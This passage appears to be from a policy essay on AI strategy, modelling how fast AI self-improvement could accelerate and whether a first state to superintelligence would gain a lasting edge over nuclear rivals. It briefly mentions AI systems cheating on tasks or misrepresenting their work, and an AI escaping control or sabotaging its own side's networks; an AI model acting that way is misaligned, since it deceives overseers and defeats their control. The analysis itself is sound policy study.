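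Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy avoids part of this problem by neither racing to develop AI nor restricting it. Rivals can interpret this strategy more easily, but it leaves the United States less prepared to do either if necessary. RAND could keep more choices available by investing first in tools that several strategies need, such as better monitoring. Governments could also agree now on what evidence would make them change course.

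Clark notes that keeping options open is expensive. He thinks current American policy mostly resembles Acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a faster engine while ignoring the seatbelts and brakes. The United States may therefore be losing options without having decided to give them up.

### Conflicts within a single plan

Some measures, such as MAIM and the protection of AI projects from attack, can't work together at full strength, and putting them in the same document wouldn't make them compatible.

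Separate plans would not remove these conflicts either. One department might strengthen data centres while another assured China that they would remain vulnerable. A joint plan would at least force the departments to notice the contradiction and ask political leaders to choose.

The more serious worry is that a single plan could repeat the same mistake everywhere. If planners wrongly assumed that AI systems could reliably monitor one another, the companies, inspectors and armed forces that relied on this method could all fail at once. Independent institutions would be more likely to use different methods, some of which might still work. An integrated response should therefore coordinate these institutions' goals without requiring them to use the same technology or forecasts.

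### Emergency powers

A government might need to stop dangerous research within days, but the power to do so would be open to abuse. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow research at every company except one it favoured. That company could then gain the kind of secret lead the rule was meant to prevent.

Bostrom and colleagues go further and want someone to be able to take drastic measures, such as intensive worldwide surveillance or suppressing dangerous scientific knowledge, if nothing else could prevent a global catastrophe. That could be a "singleton", a single decision-making authority at the highest level of the world order, though a leader who wanted such power would have a reason to exaggerate the danger.

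Emergency powers have outlasted emergencies before. In February 1933, the day after a fire at the German parliament, President Paul von Hindenburg signed a decree suspending freedom of speech and assembly. The Nazis used it to arrest their opponents, and it remained in force until their regime fell in 1945.

Several rules could make these powers harder to abuse. The law could state in advance what evidence would trigger them and apply the same limits to every company with comparable systems. It could also require more than one institution to approve their use, and it could make them expire unless the legislature renewed them. Independent inspectors could check that paused projects, including the government's own, had really stopped.

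These rules would also have to suit the speed of an intelligence explosion. Six months might be a reasonable limit for ordinary emergency powers, but if AI progress were ten times faster than today, a favoured company could gain five years' worth of progress in that time. A 30-day limit would reduce this to about ten months. Legislators would then have to review complicated technical evidence every month, so they would need trained staff and trustworthy AI tools before the first emergency began.

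## How fast AI progress could accelerate

The choice between mutual restraint and threats of sabotage depends partly on how fast AI would improve once it did most AI research. Mazarr expects many small advances, while Hendrycks and Khoja fear a sudden, large one.

### How much of the research AI does

AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% by May 2026, according to company figures cited by Chan and colleagues. Engineers may still decide what the code should do and check the result, so these figures overstate how much of the research AI does.

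A stricter measure is the share of research that AI completes with only high-level supervision. At Anthropic, that share rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. In September, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days, as Chan and colleagues note in a summary of their paper.

These figures don't show how much faster the research goes. Suppose a project takes 100 days of work, done one after another, and AI does 26 of them instantly. The project still takes 74 days, so it goes only 1.35 times as fast.

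Another way to track automation is by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The safety organisation METR found that this length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the recent trend continues, by mid-2028 AI could complete projects that take experts several months.

Evaluators are running short of tasks long enough to test how long AI models can work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

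### How much faster progress has become

The best evidence on speed comes from an 11-week study METR staff conducted at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on models, compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

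The estimate depends on which models and benchmarks METR included. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that it fell to 1.4 times when METR added other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not be typical of real work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore can't check much of the reasoning.

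METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, but companies also use compute to test ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that AI's share is below 50%. He argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. He uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, doubling both labour and research compute would double progress, but nearly half of the gain would come from compute.

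He bases his estimate on what Anthropic had reason to do, so data on the company's research compute could prove him wrong. If he is right, part of the acceleration depends on a growing supply of chips and wouldn't continue in an intelligence explosion driven only by software.

A new method can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. At the time, AI was doing very little research on its own.

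Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026) works through the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in METR's study.

1. Overall progress comes from better software and more training compute. If only software speeds up, it has to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total.
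2. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase needed today is probably higher, perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold, which fits her estimate. But estimates differ on how large a gain it would take to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that it would be enough for researchers to work 5 times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that it would take a gain of roughly 40-fold, about ten times what it observed at the time. If Anthropic was right, a 12-fold gain couldn't explain the doubling.

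Staff reports are also unreliable. In an early 2025 trial by METR, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. When METR repeated the trial with later tools, the developers who returned were about 18% faster with AI, but the result was also consistent with no gain. METR (2026) thinks the true gain could be much higher, because the trial missed some of the developers and tasks that benefit most. In a separate May review, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

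Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is roughly a doubling in pace that is plausibly due to AI. In its filing for a stock-market listing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

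### A model of the feedback loop

A doubling of the pace is not yet an intelligence explosion. To study whether progress would keep accelerating after AI took over all the research, Chan and colleagues use a model from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- **A** is the quality of AI software, such as how efficiently it uses compute, and **dA/dt** is how fast A improves.
- **E** is the effective amount of research labour.
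- **λ** (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice the labour produces twice the progress.
- **β** (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. Labour is then proportional to software quality, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the model gives dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, cA^(λ−β).

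The growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or r, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. When r is 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate, and when r is below 1, it slows down.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimated r from historical data on three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the results, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and calculate how long it would take for progress to become ten times faster:

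1. The difference λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.
3. The first takes 4.5 months, based on how fast software improvements currently reduce the compute needed for training.
4. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting level after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

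A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

Ho and Whitfill's data are also compatible with progress slowing down. Their 90% interval for one of the three areas starts at r = 0.727. If β stays at 1.01, λ is then 0.73 and λ − β is about −0.28. Each doubling takes 2^0.28 (about 1.21) times as long as the last, so nine doublings take 4.5 × (1.21^9 − 1)/(1.21 − 1), or about 98 months.

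The interval for another area starts even lower, at 0.38. The table shows how long nine doublings, a 512-fold improvement, would take at different values of r.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Pace at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.39** | 76% | 17 months | 11 times today's |
| **1** | 100% | 3.4 years | Same as today's |
| **0.727** | 121% | About 8 years | One-sixth of today's |
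| **0.38** | 154% | About 34 years | One-fiftieth of today's |

These calculations start from today's pace, but full automation could add many researchers at once. If it immediately increased effective labour tenfold, then with λ at 0.73 progress would start about 5.4 times as fast (10^0.73). Nine doublings would take 18 months instead of 98, although each would still take longer than the last. So if r is below 1, progress cannot keep accelerating, but it could still be dangerously fast for a time.

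### Why r is hard to estimate

The average λ of 1.40 looks suspiciously high. It implies that twice as many researchers would make 2.6 times as much progress. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be just under 1 and progress wouldn't accelerate.

One possible explanation is that the data come from years in which compute grew quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers in the estimates may have come from more chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the estimated r too high for a period in which the number of chips hardly grew.

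Estimates of r could also be too low, because most leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use tools. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the people who published papers, which could bias the result in either direction. Economists have tested these models on growth of a few per cent a year, so the models may not apply to an intelligence explosion.

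### Compute for experiments

The model leaves out the chips that researchers need to test their ideas. If a company has enough chips for 100 useful tests a month, a million AI researchers will still have to share those 100 tests. They might choose better ones, but most of the extra labour would be wasted.

How fast AI progress could accelerate depends heavily on how much compute a useful test needs. Suppose a company can use as much compute for research each month as one leading training run takes. It could run 100 tests a month if each needs 1% of that compute, or 10,000 if each needs 0.01%.

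Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this problem in 2025. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data suggest a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms alone wouldn't solve the problem. They would reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they would also let the company train a more advanced model, and its next experiments would have to match that scale.

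Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might get better at this, although small tests can still mislead. Greenblatt's formula gives an intermediate estimate that ten times the labour with the same compute would make software progress about 3.5 times as fast.

### Data

AI models have learned mostly from text on the internet and from examples written by experts. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress past 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are.

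Developers have found a partial solution in mathematics and programming. A model attempts many problems, a computer checks the answers, and the model learns from its successes. AI research suits this method well because a system can change training code and quickly measure whether the change helps, whereas in biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment.

AI could therefore become superhuman at AI research while remaining weaker in other areas. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, uses this possibility to criticise a forecast by the AI Futures Project. Relying partly on METR's findings, the group gives a 35–65% chance that AI will match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. Tadepalli replies that faster AI research at Anthropic is evidence that AI research will soon be automated, but not that the resulting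 systems will quickly master everything else.

### Training runs and the length of each cycle

In the 17-month example, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but training a leading model from scratch can take three months or more. To keep up that pace, a company would have to greatly improve existing models or train new ones much faster. Nobody knows how far either approach could go.

Ord shows why such delays matter. In the example, the doublings get shorter so quickly that the equation gives infinitely many of them within about 19 months. In reality, each cycle of the feedback loop takes some time. Ord proves that AI could reach infinite capability in a finite time only if the cycles shortened towards zero fast enough. If every cycle took at least a day, this couldn't happen, no matter how much each one achieved.

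An old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff illustrates the difference between unlimited acceleration and acceleration that levels off. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The total time, 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ..., approaches four years, at which point computers would become infinitely fast. If no doubling could take less than three months, the pace would instead level off at four doublings a year.

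That would still be a 16-fold improvement every year. A minimum length for each cycle rules out infinite growth, but progress could still be fast enough to overwhelm governments. Ord also finds that progress could keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite if each cycle brought larger gains than the last. He considers this outcome more likely than earlier models suggested.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) counts the whole delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting gain in research productivity, and notes that some of the gain may be lost on the way. The delay includes more than training, because a company has to test and deploy a new model before it can help build the next one. If testing and deployment took three months and couldn't be shortened, cutting training from three months to one would reduce the whole cycle only from six months to four.

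### Tasks that resist automation

A few tasks that only people can do could limit how much AI speeds up a whole project. If AI instantly completed 90 days' work on a 100-day project, the remaining 10 days would limit the speed-up to ten times. To make the project 100 times faster, AI would have to instantly complete 99 days' work.

Finding out why an experiment went wrong may be one such task. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, so people have to step in.

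In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's benchmark index, met the standard the group expects of its employees, according to its *Our latest work*. A high benchmark score therefore doesn't show that a model can replace a researcher.

These weaknesses make a fully automated laboratory less likely in the near future, but they may not last. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI sometimes predicts more accurately than human experts which research ideas will succeed, even though deciding what to research might seem especially hard to automate. AI can also compensate for mediocre judgement by testing more ideas, if it has enough compute.

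AI progress could also accelerate while people are still involved in the research. In a 2026 model of both software and hardware research, Tom Davidson and three co-authors found that an intelligence explosion could happen despite bottlenecks if automation advanced quickly enough. Nobody has good data on how soon AI will take over the remaining tasks, which determines whether an explosion will happen.

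### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that people who predict an intelligence explosion bear the burden of proof. Accelerating growth rarely lasts long, so a claim that intelligence will grow this way for a long time needs unusually strong evidence. He expects growth to slow because good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and computers face physical limits.

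The model above already includes the first of these reasons, since β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, but they don't know how much progress is possible before then. If AI could improve a thousandfold first, the limits would offer little protection.

Thorstad also points out that huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance. For example, computers' chess ratings rose at a fairly steady rate while their processing power grew exponentially. If intelligence works the same way, a vast increase in research effort might raise it only slowly.

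How fast AI progress looks depends on the scale used to measure it. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score ten times as many points as that opponent, and one rated 800 points above can expect to score 100 times as many. A steady rise in rating therefore produces an exponential rise in the ratio of expected scores. As Ord notes, intelligence has no agreed scale. The same progress could therefore look steady on one measure and explosive on another. The security implications depend on what the systems can do, such as how quickly they find flaws in software.

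Thorstad's point about the burden of proof has weakened somewhat, because METR has since measured an acceleration. But one year of faster progress is limited evidence. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, cautions that gains over a few generations don't show that progress will keep accelerating.

### Experiments in the physical world

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, November 2026) makes a different case against very fast progress, arguing that a more intelligent researcher chooses better experiments but still has to wait for the results. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, for example, but didn't detect it until 2012.

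Suppose one in ten ideas is good, and a researcher recognises a good idea 10% of the time and otherwise picks at random. The researcher's chance of choosing well is then 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1), or 19%. A perfect researcher would choose well every time and so make discoveries about five times as fast. This advantage would grow as good ideas became rarer, but it could never exceed ten times.

Luuk tested the argument in a simulation. When each test took 100 times as long, even a perfect researcher needed about 95 times as long to make all the discoveries. Mandatory approvals also reduced the advantage of intelligence. In a digital setting, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one when no approvals were required, but only 2.8 times as fast when they were.

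The tenfold limit depends on the assumption that people recognise a good idea 10% of the time. If they did so only 1% of the time, the limit would be a hundredfold. The simulation also leaves out ways earlier discoveries can combine to make later ones possible.

Luuk accepts that testing can be very fast when the work is purely digital. Most AI research is digital, so the argument is a better reason to expect delays in medicine or weapons engineering than in AI itself.

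### Measurements that would narrow the range

Most of the data that could settle these disagreements is available only to AI companies. Published figures on automation show that AI is doing more of the work, but researchers would need other measurements to predict how much faster progress could get.

| Measurement | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| **Compute used for experiments, separate from training and AI labour** | Whether AI or extra chips caused the recent acceleration |
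| **Software progress compared with changes in labour and compute** | Whether r is above 1 |
| **How well small experiments predict large ones** | Whether compute would hold back a larger AI workforce |
| **Time from discovering an improvement to using it in research** | How short each cycle can become |
| **Tasks that still occupy human researchers** | Which bottlenecks remain |

Companies could learn more from experiments than from past data, in which labour and compute usually grew together. For example, a company could give similar teams the same AI systems but different amounts of compute. If the team with more compute made much faster progress, compute would be the main constraint. Such experiments would slow some teams, so a company in a close race might refuse to run them.

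Measuring how long each doubling takes would be simpler, but it could reveal acceleration late. In the 17-month example, the first three doublings take about ten and a half months. Officials who waited for all three before concluding that progress was accelerating would have less than seven months until it was ten times as fast as today.

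## Whether the first state to reach superintelligence would gain a lasting advantage

Very fast progress in AI would not automatically make one country dominant. But the arguments for racing, sabotage and agreed limits all rest partly on the fear that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, which means a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. For such an advantage to appear and last, four things would have to happen:

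1. A lead in AI becomes a lead in other technologies.
2. The leader turns those technologies into military or economic power it can use.
3. Rivals fail to offset this power by other means.
4. Rivals fail to copy the AI before the leader has secured its position.

The history of the atomic bomb shows how a state can develop a powerful technology first without gaining a lasting advantage. From 1945 until August 1949 only the United States had the bomb, yet the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and didn't want another world war. Spies in the Manhattan Project also helped Soviet scientists copy the design. Superintelligence might be easier to exploit, because it could design weapons, plan their production and search for rival projects.

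### Turning AI into power

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes on competition between the United States and China, argues that a state gains power from AGI only by applying it to specific valuable tasks. The AI has to perform them at a lower cost than the alternatives, and it may sometimes fail to do so. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how a small lead in AI models would become military domination when so much depends on manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances. For example, China makes most of the world's small commercial drones. If an American AI designed a better one, China might still be able to build far more of the older kind.

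James Fearon similarly argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, trained units and thousands of small decisions that people will disagree about. He suspects that the greatest military benefit would go to whichever country used AI to make its defence industry far more efficient, and its success in doing so may depend more on its politics than on its AI.

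These delays postpone the leader's advantage but don't necessarily remove it. Suppose two countries each need two years to build a fleet of drones that their AI has designed, and one gets the design six months before the other. The first country would have the only such fleet for six months, which could be long enough to win a war. In 2020 Azerbaijan, an early user of military drones, defeated Armenian forces in a war over Nagorno-Karabakh that lasted 44 days. But if AI kept improving during those two years, the leader's fleet might be out of date by the time it was built.

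A state can gain a lead in cyber attack without building factories. Fearon thinks an AI could greatly strengthen an ordinary army, at least for a while, if it could find every intruder in its own side's networks while disabling the enemy's communications. If both sides could break into each other's systems, neither could be sure its own weapons would work, and both might hesitate to start a war.

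A country that trails in AI can still do damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

### How either power could gain or lose

CNAS identifies five ways AGI could change the balance between the United States and China. Each could help or hurt the country that builds AGI, as the examples in the table show.

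| Mechanism | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Economic growth and production** | Factories produce more with fewer workers | Heavy spending on AI brings little return |
| **Influence over the world's information** | People abroad rely on its AI for news and advice | Foreign governments ban systems they distrust |
| **New military capabilities** | Its forces find and hit targets faster | Rivals arm themselves and form alliances |
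| **Misalignment or loss of control** | A rival's AI fails and sets the rival back | Its own AI escapes or sabotages its networks |
| **Political effects** | Allies move closer to get access to its AI | Mass unemployment divides its society |

The fourth mechanism is that the first country to reach AGI is also the first to risk losing control of it, with no one else's mistakes to learn from. This makes it harder to see the race as a contest with a winner.

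CNAS also distinguishes four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. The second phase may be the most dangerous, because the trailing state could see it as its last chance to intervene. But the report warns that the phases might blur together if AGI doesn't arrive at a single, visible moment.

In September 1949 an American aircraft over the Pacific collected radioactive dust that revealed the first Soviet atomic test. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, points out that superintelligence would probably leave no such trace, and perhaps neither side would know when it had arrived. Smith and colleagues describe a RAND exercise in which a leading American company told the government that it had passed what it considered the threshold for AGI. The participants worried most about whether officials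 had the expertise to judge such claims.

### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of whether AI could bring dominance. Goldstein and Salib ask whether AGI could end the nuclear deterrence that has kept the superpowers from fighting. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed what makes a state strong. A conventional war is like a wrestling match, in which size and skill usually decide the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make invading it extremely dangerous for any country.

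To escape this situation, a state with superintelligence would have to destroy its rival's weapons before the rival could launch them, or stop nearly all of them in flight.

Some countries hide nuclear missiles on submarines or on trucks that move around large areas of countryside. Some experts think both are getting easier to find. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that more accurate weapons and better sensors were already making nuclear forces more vulnerable. AI could increase that vulnerability by combining faint clues from satellites, drones and underwater microphones.

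History supports both sides of this dispute. During the Cold War, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines with networks of underwater microphones. The Soviet navy eventually learned how exposed its submarines were, partly from John Walker, an American who spied for the Soviets. It then built quieter submarines and kept many of its missile submarines in defended waters near home. In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, and investigators could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Both sensors and decoys have improved enormously since then.

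An attacker would also need near-perfect results. Suppose a country has 5 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each submarine and a 99% chance of destroying each launcher. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying everything is 0.95^5 × 0.99^100, or about 28%. Even with a 99.9% chance of destroying each target, the attacker would face a 10% chance of retaliation. It could never rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy, so its leaders would be risking their cities on an untested forecast.

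The outcomes might not be independent, though, because one flaw in the launchers' shared communications could disable them all. Fearon replies that states can isolate these networks from the internet much more strictly and use printed code tables as a backup. Cutting communications would also give only a temporary advantage, because the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the defenders restored contact.

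Greater intelligence doesn't help much against an opponent who acts at random. If a submarine's captain chooses among 100 patrol areas with a random number generator, a superintelligence has no better chance of guessing the area than anyone else. To find the submarine, an attacker would need better sensors as well as better AI, and it would have to build and deploy them. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* applies this point to war in general, where opponents learn to be unpredictable and even a perfect strategist will sometimes lose.

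**Stopping the missiles.** A defence with a 99% chance of intercepting each warhead would still have a 63% chance of letting at least one of 100 through. If the attacker added 900 decoys that looked the same as real warheads to the defence, the defence would have to intercept 1,000 objects instead of 100. Fearon adds that some newer missiles can change course unpredictably in flight.

A state can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities, and notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. That operation also supports the opposing view, since the drones damaged bombers capable of carrying nuclear weapons.

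Many of Fearon's countermeasures cost little compared with the systems they would defeat. States could use decoys or move submarines to inland waters such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of an enemy navy. But Fearon admits that he doesn't know what a state could do if AI learned to manipulate or extort its leaders. Countermeasures also take time to put in place. A country can disperse its bombers within hours, but a new class of submarine takes about a decade. The attacker faces similar delays, so a surprise is most plausible where software alone could decide the outcome or where the target has only a small arsenal.

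Some countermeasures would also make the world more dangerous. For example, missiles that need no contact after launch can't be hacked in flight, but nobody can call them back either. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

Fearon makes a strong case that AI won't let one great power safely conquer another, but that is a narrower question than whether one state could dominate the world. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the leader might be able to coerce states without them. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize territory from a non-nuclear opponent, or territory that a nuclear opponent doesn't consider vital. AI might aid a Chinese attack on Taiwan if it helped China disable American forces at the outset. He expects AI to favour defenders in land wars, because attackers have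 to cross open ground where better sensors can find them.

### How quickly rivals could copy the leader

The American atomic monopoly lasted four years, and leads in AI are currently much shorter. The best evidence on copying comes from open-weight models. Raschka (2026) measures how long they take to match the scores of earlier closed models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* On 3 December 2026, he put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. On its own index, Epoch AI finds that the gap has averaged four months since January, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October, it estimated a gap of six to seven months for cyber skills.

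Other estimates are longer. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can train their models on material that resembles a public test, so the private results may be a better guide. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the historical gap at 6–18 months.

At today's pace, a three-month lead is useful but rarely decisive, because a rival gets a similar model before most armies have written a contract for the first one. If AI progress became ten times faster and rivals stayed three months behind, that lead would cover ten times as much progress.

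| Estimate | Gap today | Progress covered at ten times the speed, in years at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| **Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro** | 93 days | 2.5 |
| **Epoch AI, general ability** | 4 months | 3.3 |
| **Raschka, Amazon's Ergo** | 177 days | 4.8 |
| **Epoch AI, cyber skills** | 6–7 months | 5–5.8 |
| **Private benchmarks** | 8–10 months | 6.7–8.3 |

The effect on the size of the lead is even larger, because improvements multiply. Suppose the efficiency of AI software doubles every 4.5 months, the starting rate in Chan and colleagues' calculation. A rival that is 93 days behind then needs 2^0.68, or about 1.6 times as many chips as the leader to do the same work. If the doubling time fell to two weeks (a tenth as long), the rival would need 2^6.8, or more than 100 times as many. To need only 1.6 times as many, it would have to cut its lag to about nine days.

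Nobody knows whether rivals could do that. Their own AI would help them copy, and if they stole a model, they wouldn't have to rediscover how to build it. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think spying would make any advantage short-lived. But some current methods of copying depend on the leader releasing its models. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) describes "adversarial distillation", in which Chinese developers gain unauthorised access to American models and extract their capabilities. They couldn't do this to a model that a company used only internally. Open-weight comparisons don't reflect this problem because they include only released models.

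The comparisons could also understate a rival's capabilities. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working cyber attacks before releasing it. A government with access to the earlier version would have a more capable tool than the public does. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model scored 55 on a widely used index of general ability when it launched in October. At the time, only one closed model scored higher, at 58.

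Running a stolen model also takes chips. Segal puts the US share of the world's computing power in AI clusters at about 75% as of May 2025, and China's at 15%. If those shares still held and China stole the best American model, it could run only a fifth as many copies as the United States. It would then fall behind again if both countries used their copies for AI research. Segal fears that self-improving AI could widen the gap between the two leading powers and everyone else so much that the others would never catch up.

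How long the lead lasts also depends on when progress slows. If the leader's AI reached a limit in January and a rival with enough chips was still 93 days behind, the rival would reach the same limit in April, and the leader's enormous advantage would almost disappear. To keep it, the leader would have to use those three months to do something its rival couldn't reverse, such as crippling the rival's AI programme or taking control of the supply of chips. Doing this to a nuclear power would risk the retaliation that Fearon describes.

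### What this means for each strategy

The answer may differ by opponent. A lead might last against a country without nuclear weapons or chips, but be brief against China.

| Strategy | If the advantage would last | If it would be brief | If there is no real advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staying ahead** | Coming first matters enormously, and rivals have the most reason to attack | A lead buys some time for safety work and defence | Racing adds danger for little gain |
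| **Threatening sabotage** | Rivals have a strong reason to act before the leader finishes | A delay helps only if the leader could do lasting harm in the meantime | States risk war over a threat that isn't there |
| **Agreed limits** | Most valuable, but cheating pays best | Inspectors must catch cheating before it produces a usable lead | States have less to gain by cheating |
| **Resilience** | May not be enough without a nuclear deterrent | Works well if a country can hold out until it catches up | Deals with most of the danger from rival states |

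Loss of control remains a danger in every scenario, so agreed limits, and in extreme cases sabotage, could make sense even if no state could gain a lasting advantage.

CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. This would be worthwhile if the advantage was large but the United States could copy it in time. CNAS also wants American officials to rehearse when and how they might try to block a Chinese AGI project. Such planning matters most if the advantage would last.

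Governments will probably have to choose a policy before they know whether the first state to reach superintelligence would gain a lasting advantage. Fearon advises making nuclear forces harder to destroy. A state that is confident its forces would survive a first strike has less to fear from coming second, so it has less reason to race or to attack a rival that is ahead.

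## Who would do what in an integrated response

Whichever strategy governments chose, their institutions would have to act together before AI development outpaced their response. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) compares politicians to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree while an army cuts down his forest. Congress can take several years to pass a law, while AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies in four years.

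Amodei accepts that governments often have good reasons to be slow, because their powers are grave and a regulator who acts before anyone understands a technology may burden companies while missing the real danger. In 2025 Anthropic therefore supported laws that mainly required developers to disclose their safety procedures, their tests and any critical incidents. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, and he worries that governments' early steps are at least a year behind AI.

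He bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve a new aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it. Frontier AI models would likewise have to pass technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed. But aircraft are dangerous mainly once they fly, whereas an intelligence explosion could begin inside a company, with models it had never released. Governments would therefore need powers over AI research as well as products.

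### National leadership

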